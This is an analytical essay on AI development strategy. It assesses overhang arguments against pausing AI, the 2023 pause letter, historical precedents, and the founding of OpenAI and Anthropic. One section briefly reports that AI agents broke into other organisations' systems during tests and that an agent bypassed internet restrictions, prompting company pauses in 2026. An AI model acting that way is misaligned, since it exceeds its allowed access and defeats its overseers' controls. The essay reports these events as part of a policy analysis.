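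This conclusion was convenient for a company that was already moving fast, and one reader of the LessWrong post suspected that Altman had chosen the policy first and found the reason afterward. Another reader did not see how the argument worked, because developers in 2023 still had plenty of room to increase their spending, so a very early AGI would have arrived with a large overhang. The largest training runs have kept growing quickly since then, which supports this objection.

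Someone replied that Altman was probably comparing an early AGI with one that came after a ten-year halt. The argument is sounder on that reading, but it only supports avoiding a halt and restart, not hurrying. Ten years of steady work would produce AGI at about the same time as a ten-year halt followed by a sprint, without building up a stock of unused progress.

*OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a reply on Astral Codex Ten, offers a guess at the fuller reasoning. The aim is to lengthen the period between an AI somewhat smarter than people and one far beyond them. If researchers have already found the best algorithms by then, an AI can improve only by getting more machines, which is slow and hard to hide. But if good algorithms remain undiscovered, the AI might find them itself and improve before anyone notices. The post expresses doubt that this justifies speed. Earlier sprints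 had not given DeepMind or OpenAI a lasting lead, and safety researchers said existing systems already gave them as much work as they could handle. The plan also relies on companies and governments behaving well later, when the stakes are higher.

A year after Altman's post, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. Lovely argued in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* that this contradicted the post, because more chips would enlarge the overhang Altman had claimed to worry about. Lovely predicted that he would not get the $7 trillion, but noted that 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment. Daniel (2024) reported in *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* that Altman told his critics they could "grind to help secure our collective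 future" or write Substacks predicting failure. Altman was still planning to expand hardware in August 2025, when he said that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*).

Altman has a partial defence, because chips that go straight into use do not create an overhang, and by 2026 AI companies were using every chip they could get. But he argued in 2023 that AGI should arrive while computing power was still scarce, and trying to multiply the world's supply of chips works against that. The contradiction is some evidence about how firmly Altman held the view, but not about whether a pause would lead to a jump.

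### The letter of March 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter quoted Altman's post, which had said that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of computing power for new models, and added, "That point is now." Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other research and the use of systems already on the market could continue.

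More than 30,000 people signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, according to Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). The pause did not happen. Six months after the letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that work on advanced AI was "still charging ahead", although the letter had made it more normal to voice deep fears about the technology.

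Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023) reviews a debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous, and reports that the organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause. One of the main objections was the overhang argument that a pause would slow the search for better algorithms only slightly and would not slow hardware at all, so half a year of gradual progress would turn into one jump. Another was that companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. These objections conflict, because if nobody was going to train a larger model in those six months, the pause would postpone very little and leave little to catch up on.

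The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supported the letter. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, he considered the overhang a reasonable objection but thought six months was too short for it to matter. Rough arithmetic supports this view. If a dollar buys 40% more computing power each year, it buys about 18% more after six months. That is too small an increase to call a jump, so the claim has to be about pauses that last for years.

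The claim concerns what would happen if most developers stopped for a long time and then restarted. No such pause has happened, so nobody can grade the claim directly. Believers and doubters both expected progress to continue without a pause, so the years since 2023, like the years without a foom, are not evidence for either side. The claim can still be tested indirectly, by examining the proposed mechanism and looking at other technologies that stopped and restarted.

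### Two models of a three-year pause

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, by Zach Stein-Perlman, compares two simple models. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and developers return to it as soon as the pause ends. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere in between but does not know where.

Suppose that effective computing power normally grows tenfold a year, close to the rate in Crox's check of the biological-anchors forecast. It starts at 1, and a pause lasts three years:

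| Time since the pause began | No pause | Return to the old curve | Resume at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 years, just before the end | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 years, just after the end | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 4 years | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 6 years | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

After a three-year pause, progress might return to the old curve, with a thousandfold increase arriving at once and leaving the world where it would have been anyway. If it instead resumes at the old rate, there is no jump and everything comes three years late.

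Even if progress fully returns to the old curve after a pause, a dangerous system does not arrive earlier than it would have without the pause. Suppose such a system needs 100 times the starting amount of compute. Without a pause, it arrives after two years, and researchers spend those years studying weaker systems. If progress returns to the old curve after a three-year pause, the system arrives after three years, but researchers have had no intermediate systems to study. If progress instead resumes at the old rate, the system arrives after five years, and researchers still have two years to study weaker ones.

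So someone who opposes a pause because of the overhang has to argue that, in this example, two years of experience with weaker systems are worth more than one extra calendar year. That could well be true. Stein-Perlman thinks time is most valuable close to the end, when researchers have more powerful models to study and a clearer idea of what they are facing. But if the dangerous system needed 10,000 times the starting amount, it would arrive after four years with or without the pause. Researchers would still have the final year, from 1,000 to 10,000, and would lose only earlier, less useful years.

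Which model is closer to the truth depends on what keeps improving during the pause. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* adds up the logarithms of investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, which amounts to multiplying the three. The tenfold yearly growth could consist of a factor of 2.4 from higher spending, 1.4 from cheaper chips and 3 from better algorithms. The last figure is the one Crox used, and the other two are round guesses. After three years:

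| What keeps improving during the pause | Jump available at the end | Equivalent in normal progress |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | None |
| Chips | 2.7 times | 5 months |
| Chips, and algorithms at half speed | 14 times | 14 months |
| Chips and algorithms | 74 times | 22 months |
| Chips, algorithms and readiness to spend | 1,000 times | 3 years |

If all AI research stopped and only chips improved, the jump after a pause would be modest. But the 2023 letter asked for a limit on only the largest training runs, so researchers could have kept looking for better algorithms. A narrow pause like this would lead to a larger jump than a broad one. This is awkward for supporters of a pause, because companies and governments are more likely to accept a narrow one.

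Stein-Perlman gives several reasons to expect less than a full catch-up after a pause. Developers learn from each large training run how to do the next, so a huge run would go worse after three idle years than after a series of smaller runs. Better AI systems also lead to further progress by bringing in revenue, attracting recruits and speeding up research, and a pause interrupts this.

The restriction would also have to end suddenly. Stein-Perlman suggests that it might expire, a court might strike it down, or a government alarmed by a rival's advance might repeal it. If the limit instead rose a little every year, there would be much less to catch up on. In the debate that *Pause For Thought* reviews, Nora Belrose doubted that governments could manage a gradual exit, because countries outside the agreement would be catching up and political pressure to lift the pause would grow. Her objection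 is plausible, but it applies to a pause that some countries refuse to join, and in that case AI progress would not have stopped.

### Heninger's search for precedents

Jeffrey Heninger looked for the same pattern in other technologies. He wanted cases where something external, such as a war or a regulation, stopped progress while an important input kept improving, and progress then caught up. His answer, in the summary of AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, is "No."

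He used a database of 135 entries, most of which track a technology's average cost and output over time, and 21 case studies in which AI Impacts had looked for sudden jumps in progress. Together they gave him several hundred graphs. He searched these for a clear trend, then a stop, then fast growth back to the trend, and investigated the cause whenever he found this pattern. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

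The closest match was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Someone set a new record in 1947, but significant progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. Speeds then rose extremely quickly for two years. This is how an overhang should work, with a better input available before people use it. But the record did not quite return to its old trend, and it soon stalled again. Heninger adds that few people spent much money on record-breaking cars. Someone might have fitted a jet engine sooner if the record had been more important.

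The graph for optical cables looks even more like an overhang, but nothing external had stopped progress. Engineers had reached the limits of one design, and the next needed three changes at once to work. American Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933, was an external stop of the right kind, and industry in general improved during it. Heninger could not find comparable data on alcohol production costs before and after. People drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

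After Heninger published, a reader suggested warships as a possible example of overhang. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleship construction until 1936, while aircraft and their engines kept improving. The United States then built ships very quickly during the Second World War. Heninger compared the total tonnage of several navies and found something like an overhang for the US navy, possibly one for Italy's, and none for the other great powers. A specialist in naval history then persuaded him that the figures were unreliable, with some off by a factor of ten. Even good figures would be hard to interpret, because a country at war spends far more on ships whether or not a treaty limited it earlier.

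Heninger's sample includes several hundred graphs, but a technology that never stopped, or that stopped for internal reasons, is not evidence about what follows an external pause. He does not count how many of his cases had one. Of those he describes in detail, the land speed record partly caught up, Prohibition lacks the necessary data, and the navies are too uncertain to use. The study therefore supports its more careful conclusion, that catch-up growth is uncommon and should not be the default expectation, much better than it supports the "No" at the top.

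Heninger's explanations may be more useful than his count. Temporary bans tend to last, because the people who won the ban are still there when it is due to expire and the industry that opposed it is weaker. Even when scientists lifted their 1974 moratorium on experiments with recombinant DNA, they replaced it with strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and, more slowly, skilled people. Heninger points out that nobody expects an overhang in nuclear power. The cost of building American reactors fell quickly in the 1960s, until tighter regulation reversed the trend. If costs had kept falling at that rate, reactors would now be about a million times cheaper, but even campaigners for looser rules hope only to cut costs tenfold.

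The main objection to his comparison came from a reader at AI Impacts, who argued that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, which a pause would stop. AI may instead depend mainly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. Heninger's study already contains a reply: AI developers buy a large share of the chips in question, so chipmakers would invest less if those customers had to stop. Chipmakers differ in this from makers of jet engines, who never relied on sales to racing drivers.

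One reply to this claim is that a pause would also slow chip production. That reply is stronger in 2026 than in 2023 if the pause stops people from using AI as well as training it, because AI companies now pay for much more of the chip industry's growth. It is much weaker if the pause covers only training, because companies would keep buying chips to run their existing models. At its recent pace, world AI computing capacity would grow about 35-fold in three years. When the pause ended, developers could move part of that capacity to training, although they would have to take it from paying customers.

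### The company pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026 two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, stopped some of their work after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is trained on how well it does. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the pause lasted two weeks and covered training meant to prepare the latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

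OpenAI announced a broader stop in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) quoted its plan to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The wording leaves some doubt about whether training without tools could continue. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

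The August pauses were too short to show a catch-up jump. When the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, two weeks of growth comes to about 6%. Even if OpenAI had returned to its old curve immediately, a 6% step would have been too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between one model and the next. OpenAI began to release a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, but this was not a catch-up jump. Reuters had reported on 7 August that OpenAI was already worried about Astra's abilities, so the model was not a product of the restart.

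The pauses were also too narrow, because other developers kept training and chipmakers kept selling. Even if it lasts for years, a pause at one company is a poor guide to a general pause. The company could make a larger jump afterward by copying what its rivals learned in the meantime, whereas a general pause would leave much less to copy. Its jump could also be smaller than after a general pause if its staff and customers left for those rivals.

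The August pauses provide a little evidence about how pauses start and end. Anthropic paused some of its work about six months after Semafor reported that the company had dropped its formal pledge to pause, so a developer may stop without a binding promise. OpenAI restarted within weeks, whereas Heninger expects temporary bans to last a long time. But he was writing mainly about laws and regulations, and a company can reverse its decision much more easily than a legislature can repeal a law.

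OpenAI's restart also bears slightly on the two models. On 28 August the company went ahead with the run it had postponed, as the old-rate model would predict, instead of skipping to a larger one. But after so short a delay, it had little reason to do anything else. The September pause would be more informative if it lasted a year or more, because OpenAI would then have many more chips. Its records would show whether it resumed the postponed work or went straight to the training run it would have reached without the pause.

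## Founding OpenAI

The founders announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company with $1 billion in pledges. They thought human-level AI would come whatever they did, and they did not want Google to control it. Some people who share their worry about AI now think the founders made the danger worse by starting a race. Nobody can check that claim the way they can check a forecast about chips or an Olympiad. People who disagree about the decision to found OpenAI mostly disagree about what would have happened without it.

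The founders' reasoning is easier to grade, because a good deal of it survives in writing.

### What the founders wrote at the time

Elon Musk, one of the founders, sued OpenAI in 2024, and the case made many early emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on LessWrong, begins with a message to Musk on 25 May 2015 from Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" with about 50 of the best researchers and a nonprofit to hold the technology for the world.

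By June the mission was to build the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Altman proposed a board of five, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, to decide what was good for the world when that was unclear. Musk replied, "Agree on all". In November Altman added that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

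In these emails, the founders move directly from the view that nobody can stop AI to the view that someone other than Google should build it first. They don't discuss trying to influence Google from inside, or paying for safety research without building anything. They also treat the arrival of AI as fixed, and don't consider whether a second well-funded lab would make the first one hurry. They may have discussed these questions elsewhere. One reader of the archive concluded that people at this level act on instinct, and another replied that Musk and Altman had both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and met him in 2015. The court file can't settle how carefully the founders considered the decision, because it contains only what two opposing sides found useful.

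The fear of Google was mostly about DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress". He has since said that OpenAI exists because of his arguments with Google co-founder Larry Page, who thought digital minds should be free to compete with humans and called Musk a "specieist" for objecting. A sceptical reader of the emails suspected that Musk would have found another reason to build AI himself.

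People worried about AI had helped DeepMind get started. Musk and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn were early investors, and DeepMind's founders used a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute to pitch to Peter Thiel, who became their biggest backer. Musk and Thiel then both appeared on OpenAI's list of funders. Musk evidently did not think his stake in DeepMind gave him enough influence. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic.

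The Future of Life Institute also played some part in OpenAI's founding. In January 2015 it brought AI researchers and people worried about AI, including Musk, together in Puerto Rico and published an open letter on making AI safe. Years later, two people argued on a forum about how much the wider movement had contributed to OpenAI. One thought it had made the founding perhaps 5% more likely, and the other said more than 50%. Neither explained how they reached their estimate. In their published emails from 2015, the founders discuss Google and do not mention the conference, so it probably did more to spread concern about AI than to shape plans for the company.

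*OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the founders' statement on the day it came out. In it, the founders said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". On OpenAI's current web page, the sentence stops at "as possible", so anyone who grades the founders by that version will overestimate how freely they promised to spread AI.

Musk had asked for the $1 billion funding figure because $100 million would sound hopeless beside Google's or Facebook's spending, and he promised to cover whatever others didn't give. In its announcement, OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the money in the next few years. By February 2016 Altman was asking Musk for $20 million a year for three years, according to the court emails that Tech Emails lists. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that Musk eventually gave $38 million.

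### What the court has decided

Musk's lawsuit has not resolved whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury found in less than two hours that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. Under the verdict form, once jurors found the claim late, they were to skip the question of whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, as Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026) explains. Musk had wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

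Musk said he would appeal and asked the judge for a separate final judgment so that he could do it immediately. By mid-August she had not granted one, and he had not filed an appeal. His competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims are still open, and a mediator is trying to settle the whole dispute. The judge has said she doubts the competition claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI.

The emails are more useful than any verdict for grading the decision. A ruling on the merits would have settled whether OpenAI kept its promises to donors, but a company could leave the world better or worse off whether or not it kept such promises.

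### Objections before the results were in

The first critics wrote within days of the announcement, so hindsight can't have shaped what they said. On 15 December, the philosopher Patrick Lin asked who would define the "good outcome" that OpenAI promised, and added that things can go wrong even without a profit motive (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, *What Will It Take to Build Virtuous AI?*, 2015).

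Two days later, *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) raised the objection that the founders took most seriously. Scott Alexander, who now writes Astral Codex Ten, agreed that sharing AI widely makes sense if takeoff is gradual, because many AIs of similar strength would then exist. But in a hard takeoff, he argued, an AI might be as clever as a cow on 1 January and be rebuilding the solar system by February. If everyone has the code, the first person to run it on enough hardware decides what happens, and that person may be careless or malicious.

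*Will OpenAI Inadvertently Create the Problem It Is Trying to Solve* (2015) compared making AI open to publishing a nuclear bomb design in the hope that more good people than bad would build one. On the other side, *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* replied to Alexander that a fast takeoff is unlikely because an AI has to interact with the world to gain knowledge. It added that a secret AI would use so many resources that governments could find and stop it.

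Musk forwarded a link to Alexander's essay to the other founders on 2 January 2016. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, replied in under an hour, summarising the argument fairly and conceding most of it. He wrote that as AI got closer, it would "make sense to start being less open", because the "open" in the name meant that everyone should share the benefits. He thought publishing everything was still right for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup".

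So the founders accepted the main objection in private three weeks after the launch, and OpenAI did later withhold the technical details of GPT-4. This suggests good judgment but less candour, since in the announcement they strongly encouraged researchers to publish and did not mention stopping. Alexander's scenario remains untested, because no hard takeoff has occurred.

Bostrom came closer to today's complaint in a paper on openness in the spring of 2016. According to the summary quoted in O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016), he thought openness about safety measures and goals was probably good, but openness about source code and science could tighten the competition just before advanced AI arrived. A developer who stopped to use a safety method might then lose the race. He also noted the benefit Musk wanted, that a tighter race makes it harder for one developer to monopolise AI.

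Bostrom was writing about publication. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a 2017 essay, used the same argument to object to the company's existence. It argued that a credible competitor made DeepMind more dangerous, however dangerous DeepMind was on its own. The race objection therefore predates ChatGPT by about five years, and a fair judge can hold it against people who joined or funded OpenAI after 2017. The complaint that OpenAI turned language models into a mass product and set off a spending boom came later. The founders were not planning large language models in 2015, so no critic could have objected to such a plan then.

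### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal. Its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee safety and governance with one other member. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) says that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership, and the money was mainly meant to secure the board seat.

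The funder explained that it wanted to be close to a company that was trying to build transformative AI and employed top researchers, and it thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It wrote that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to be "an extraordinarily important organization", with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. This was a good forecast to make in 2017, three years before GPT-3.

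Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. On the same page, it said it had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on its technical advisers' views. The advisers turned out to be right about OpenAI's importance. But anyone reading the page in 2017 could have seen that relying so heavily on their views was a weak way to reach a $30 million decision, whatever the result.

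Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. He reasoned that the money mattered little to OpenAI, so it must have wanted the approval of the people most worried about AI. The emails released later weaken his premise. Altman had been asking Musk for $20 million a year, so half of that from one new donor was a significant sum for OpenAI.

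If the money did matter, however, the separate criticism that the grant sped OpenAI up becomes stronger. Someone close to the funder, who had reviewed the correspondence and talked to Karnofsky, rejected this criticism in a forum discussion. They argued that OpenAI already existed and would have continued without the grant, probably by turning to investors somewhat before 2019 or getting more from its first donors. A critic asked why OpenAI would give up a board seat if it had easy alternatives. The reply was that young companies routinely give seats to large backers, and that Altman's attitude had been "no worries if not".

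Another critic compared research to drawing balls from an urn, at $1 million a draw, with a 1% chance each time of a result impressive enough to attract investors. The analogy is crude, but it shows what the disagreement turns on:

| Other money OpenAI could spend first | Chance of a winning ball without the grant | With the grant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26% |
| $100 million | 63% | 73% |
| $1 billion | 99.996% | 99.997% |

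The grant made no difference to speed if the founders' pledges were reliable, but it raised OpenAI's chances by nearly ten points if OpenAI could count on only about $100 million. The person defending the grant disliked the analogy because investors do not wait for one spectacular success, and he had watched another AI lab raise several rounds on smaller milestones.

The defenders also think that the benefits outweigh any small speed-up. One suggested that making the whole race 0.001% faster would be worth it to make OpenAI 5% more focused on safety, though he thought the true speed-up was much larger. An opponent guessed that the harm from a 0.1% speed-up would outweigh the benefit of that extra focus. Both could easily be right about their own number, since if advanced AI was 20 years off, 0.001% is less than two hours and 0.1% is about a week.

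Most of what the board seat achieved is still secret. On the page, Open Philanthropy promised to ask whether the partnership had led to concrete differences at OpenAI. A forum user recalled Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, saying that it had, but that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from giving details. Karnofsky told Dwarkesh Patel that he did not accept that OpenAI was a negative force, though he called the matter "highly debatable". He granted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but weighed this against the precedents OpenAI had created and the chance to take part in its early decisions. This is a plain case of Baron and Hershey's Actor Information, because the insiders have information that outsiders can't check.

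Outsiders have therefore graded the grant by OpenAI's latest news, and their grades have varied a lot. When OpenAI promised in July 2023 to devote 20% of its computing power to controlling superhuman AI, one forum user declared that the grant had paid off. Another pointed out that the promise covered only computing power as of 2023. At the growth rate he cited, 4.2-fold a year, a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power would be less than a thousandth of what it used in 2027. OpenAI disbanded the team assigned to this work less than a year after making the promise.

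In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which still included safety-minded directors, dismissed Altman. The next day a supporter of the grant wrote that it still looked like a good bet, but feared that Altman would return and remove those directors. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left. The influence that the funder had hoped for in 2017 was largely gone after less than seven years, and the grant's value depends on how people used that influence while it lasted.

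### Three worlds without OpenAI

The first possibility is that, without OpenAI, DeepMind would have stayed alone in front. Open Philanthropy's short list from 2017 supports this, since it named only one clear rival. Some of OpenAI's first staff would probably have gone to DeepMind. It had offered one of them, John Schulman, $250,000 a year, and on the day OpenAI was announced, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make the whole team "massive counteroffers".

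Whether OpenAI did good on this baseline depends on what one thinks of DeepMind. Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that they shared his fear that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, might create one. A reader of the archive found this fear odd, since Hassabis seems to hold ordinary humane values and a clear lead for him might have been close to the best case. No dictatorship has appeared, but this doesn't show that the founders were wrong to fear one, because OpenAI was founded to prevent it and may have done so.

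A second possibility is that another lab would have scaled up language models a year or more later. Google is the obvious candidate, since its researchers invented the transformer in 2017 and its model PaLM was probably the most powerful language model for a time in 2022. But PaLM came two years after GPT-3, so it may only show that Google could copy a method once OpenAI had shown that it worked. Gwern's view in 2020 that Google's labs did not believe in scaling fits this reading.

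On this baseline, OpenAI left the world some years less before AGI and took the place of whichever company would otherwise have led. One forum writer put OpenAI at perhaps the 90th percentile of the AI companies that could have existed. He credited its unusual structure, its published plans on safety, and its promise to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to AGI first. He still concluded that these did not make up for the lost time. Someone who thinks AGI would have come only slightly later without OpenAI, or that the company leading in its place would have been much worse, should reach the opposite verdict.

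The founding of OpenAI looks worst when compared with a world in which no early race happened. Many people who were worried about AI in the early 2010s wanted above all to avoid a race, and some hoped that DeepMind could take its time. OpenAI's launch changed the mood immediately. On launch day, Altman wrote that DeepMind was planning "to go to war over this", and the next day OpenAI raised its founding team's pay from $175,000 to $275,000.

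The founders' notes on pay also contain the best evidence against this baseline. By February 2016 they had recorded a verbal offer from Facebook of about $1.25 million a year to one researcher, pay of $800,000 a year for another who already worked there, and offers of $550,000 in cash from Apple. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were all publishing research. So competition for researchers was under way before OpenAI could have caused it, although few of these companies said they were trying to build AGI.

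The second baseline seems best supported, with some of the third mixed in for the first few years. Many companies had the staff and the published methods to build larger language models, so the models would not have stayed small for long. None of these companies had shown much sign of wanting to go first. This judgment depends on motives as much as on technology, which is why people who worked in the field at the same time still disagree about it.

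### How much sooner

The published guesses at OpenAI's effect on dates are all informal comments on forums. They look as if they contradict each other, but each one takes something different away from history:

| Guess | What the guess takes away | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 months | The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, leaving the earlier research in place | Google and others seemed close to releasing their own models |
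| 6 months to 3 years | The work of OpenAI staff who joined because of AI risk or related concerns | Personal judgment, which the writer thought was higher than most people's |
| 3 to 7 years | OpenAI's decisions to scale up GPT-2 and to train models on human feedback | "Eyeballing" how few groups were in a position to try either |

The middle guess is about the date of advanced AI, and the other two are about when the public would have seen something like ChatGPT. The guess of six months to three years came up in an argument about the grant, but it is not an estimate of the grant's effect. The person who made it thought the effect of the $30 million was tiny compared with that of the people.

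Training costs give a rough check on the longest guess, a delay of seven years. The computing for GPT-3 cost about $5 million in 2020. If only chips had improved, by the factor of 1.4 a year used earlier for the pause, the same training run would have cost $1.8 million after three years and less than $500,000 after seven. If algorithms had also kept improving threefold a year, it would have cost about $67,000 after three years and a little over $200 after seven. Algorithms might well have improved more slowly without the excitement that GPT-3 caused. Even so, a three-year delay is much easier to believe than a seven-year one, which would require every university and company in the world to ignore a published method that a single research grant could pay for.

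ChatGPT needed more than a cheap GPT-3, and a low price alone doesn't lead anyone to try building a chatbot. The writer who guessed three to seven years also gave Google a 50% chance of releasing a rival to ChatGPT before 2024. Google launched its chatbot Bard in 2023. This shows how fast a large company could follow once it had seen what the public wanted, but it is very little evidence of when the company would have moved by itself.

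### Whether ChatGPT woke the public

The best argument for OpenAI is that it made AI visible to the public while AI was still weak. ChatGPT was useful enough that hundreds of millions of people tried it, and it made mistakes they could see. Google, by contrast, had kept PaLM largely to itself. After ChatGPT, specialists were no longer the only people concerned about the danger. The Future of Life Institute called for a pause less than four months after ChatGPT's release, and it is hard to imagine so many people signing such a call in 2021.

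One reply, which a forum user relayed from a private discussion, is that a good effect isn't necessarily an improvement on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that without OpenAI, a different company had frightened the public three years later with an equally weak system. People would have had just as much warning before AI became dangerous, and the danger would have arrived three years later. By this reasoning, OpenAI gets credit only if the public woke up at a weaker level of AI than it otherwise would have. A second forum writer added that nearly any company would have sold an impressive product, so OpenAI deserves no special thanks for doing so.

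The person who relayed the reply accepted its logic but doubted that people would have been as alarmed. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and GPT-4 all appeared within four months. If Google had instead released slightly better systems every six months, people might have got used to each one and never become alarmed. If this is true, the added alarm was a real counterfactual gain, and it came from the speed that critics complain about.

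Language models also gave safety researchers something to study. Some forum writers think that most earlier research on controlling AI assumed the wrong kind of system and came to nothing, so the years that OpenAI cost were worth little. Whether this helps OpenAI depends on what decides the date of AGI. Suppose that AGI arrives in 2035 and that, without OpenAI, the first good chatbots would have come in 2026 instead of 2022:

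| What decides the date of AGI | AGI without OpenAI | Years between chatbots and AGI, without OpenAI | With OpenAI | Years by which OpenAI hastened AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the price of computing | 2035 | 9 | 13 | 0 |
| AGI follows chatbots after a fixed interval | 2039 | 13 | 13 | 4 |
| The race also makes the interval three years shorter | 2042 | 16 | 13 | 7 |

In the first row, OpenAI gives researchers four extra years with the right kind of system and does no harm. Altman's argument that an early start is safer assumes something close to this. In the second row, researchers have as long with language models as they would have had anyway, and the world loses four years in which it could have prepared in other ways. In the third row, OpenAI does harm on both counts.

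The writer who described the two extremes, in which either computing power or new ideas are the only limit, thought the second row was closest to the truth, because language models are impressive enough to drive the work that follows them. The boom since 2022 is evidence against the first row. Companies have built nearly all of today's AI computing capacity since then, and much of the money came because chatbots sold, so OpenAI did affect how fast computing power grew. Choosing between the second and third rows is harder, because it depends on whether Google, had it gone first in 2026 with no close rival, would have spent as fast as the whole industry has since 2022.

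## Founding Anthropic

At the end of 2020, Dario Amodei and six colleagues resigned from OpenAI, and early in 2021 they founded Anthropic. Seven more OpenAI staff soon joined them. Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president for research and had co-led the team that built GPT-3. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, cites someone who spoke to Amodei at the time and said Amodei distrusted Altman. Amodei declined to comment on this.

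Anthropic's founders had an advantage over OpenAI's because they had spent years at a leading AI company and had seen how their own research affected the pace of the field. Anyone grading their reasoning can therefore hold it to a higher standard.

### The bet as a chain

Little record of that reasoning survives from 2021. When it announced its first $124 million of funding, Anthropic (2021) said it would make research advances that led to "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy those systems for people's benefit. It expected to focus on research at first. The announcement did not discuss rivals or governments.

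The fuller argument comes from later years. In Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), a podcast interview, the siblings described a "focused research bet" and said how they hoped to influence other companies. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) set out the strategy at length. It starts from the belief that very powerful AI may arrive within a decade, and that people have to prepare for this even if they would prefer slower progress. The rest is a chain, and each link makes a prediction:

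| Link | Year of statement | What it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research needs large models, built in-house | 2022 | Anthropic would learn things that researchers without such models could not |
| A company can stay near the frontier without pushing it | 2022 | Its models would be about as good as its rivals', without hype |
| Rivals will copy good practice | 2022 | Other companies would adopt similar safety rules |
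| Governments will build on those rules | 2022 to 2024 | Voluntary rules would become law |
| Profit need not override safety | 2022 | Safety would win when the two conflicted |

In 2024, Jack Clark, a co-founder, told Perrigo that Anthropic's essential bet was to show that safer technology makes more money. But Amodei has told Fortune that when the founders started, "we didn't have any idea about how we would make money". Someone who grades the 2021 decision by Anthropic's revenue is therefore partly grading a bet that the founders made later.

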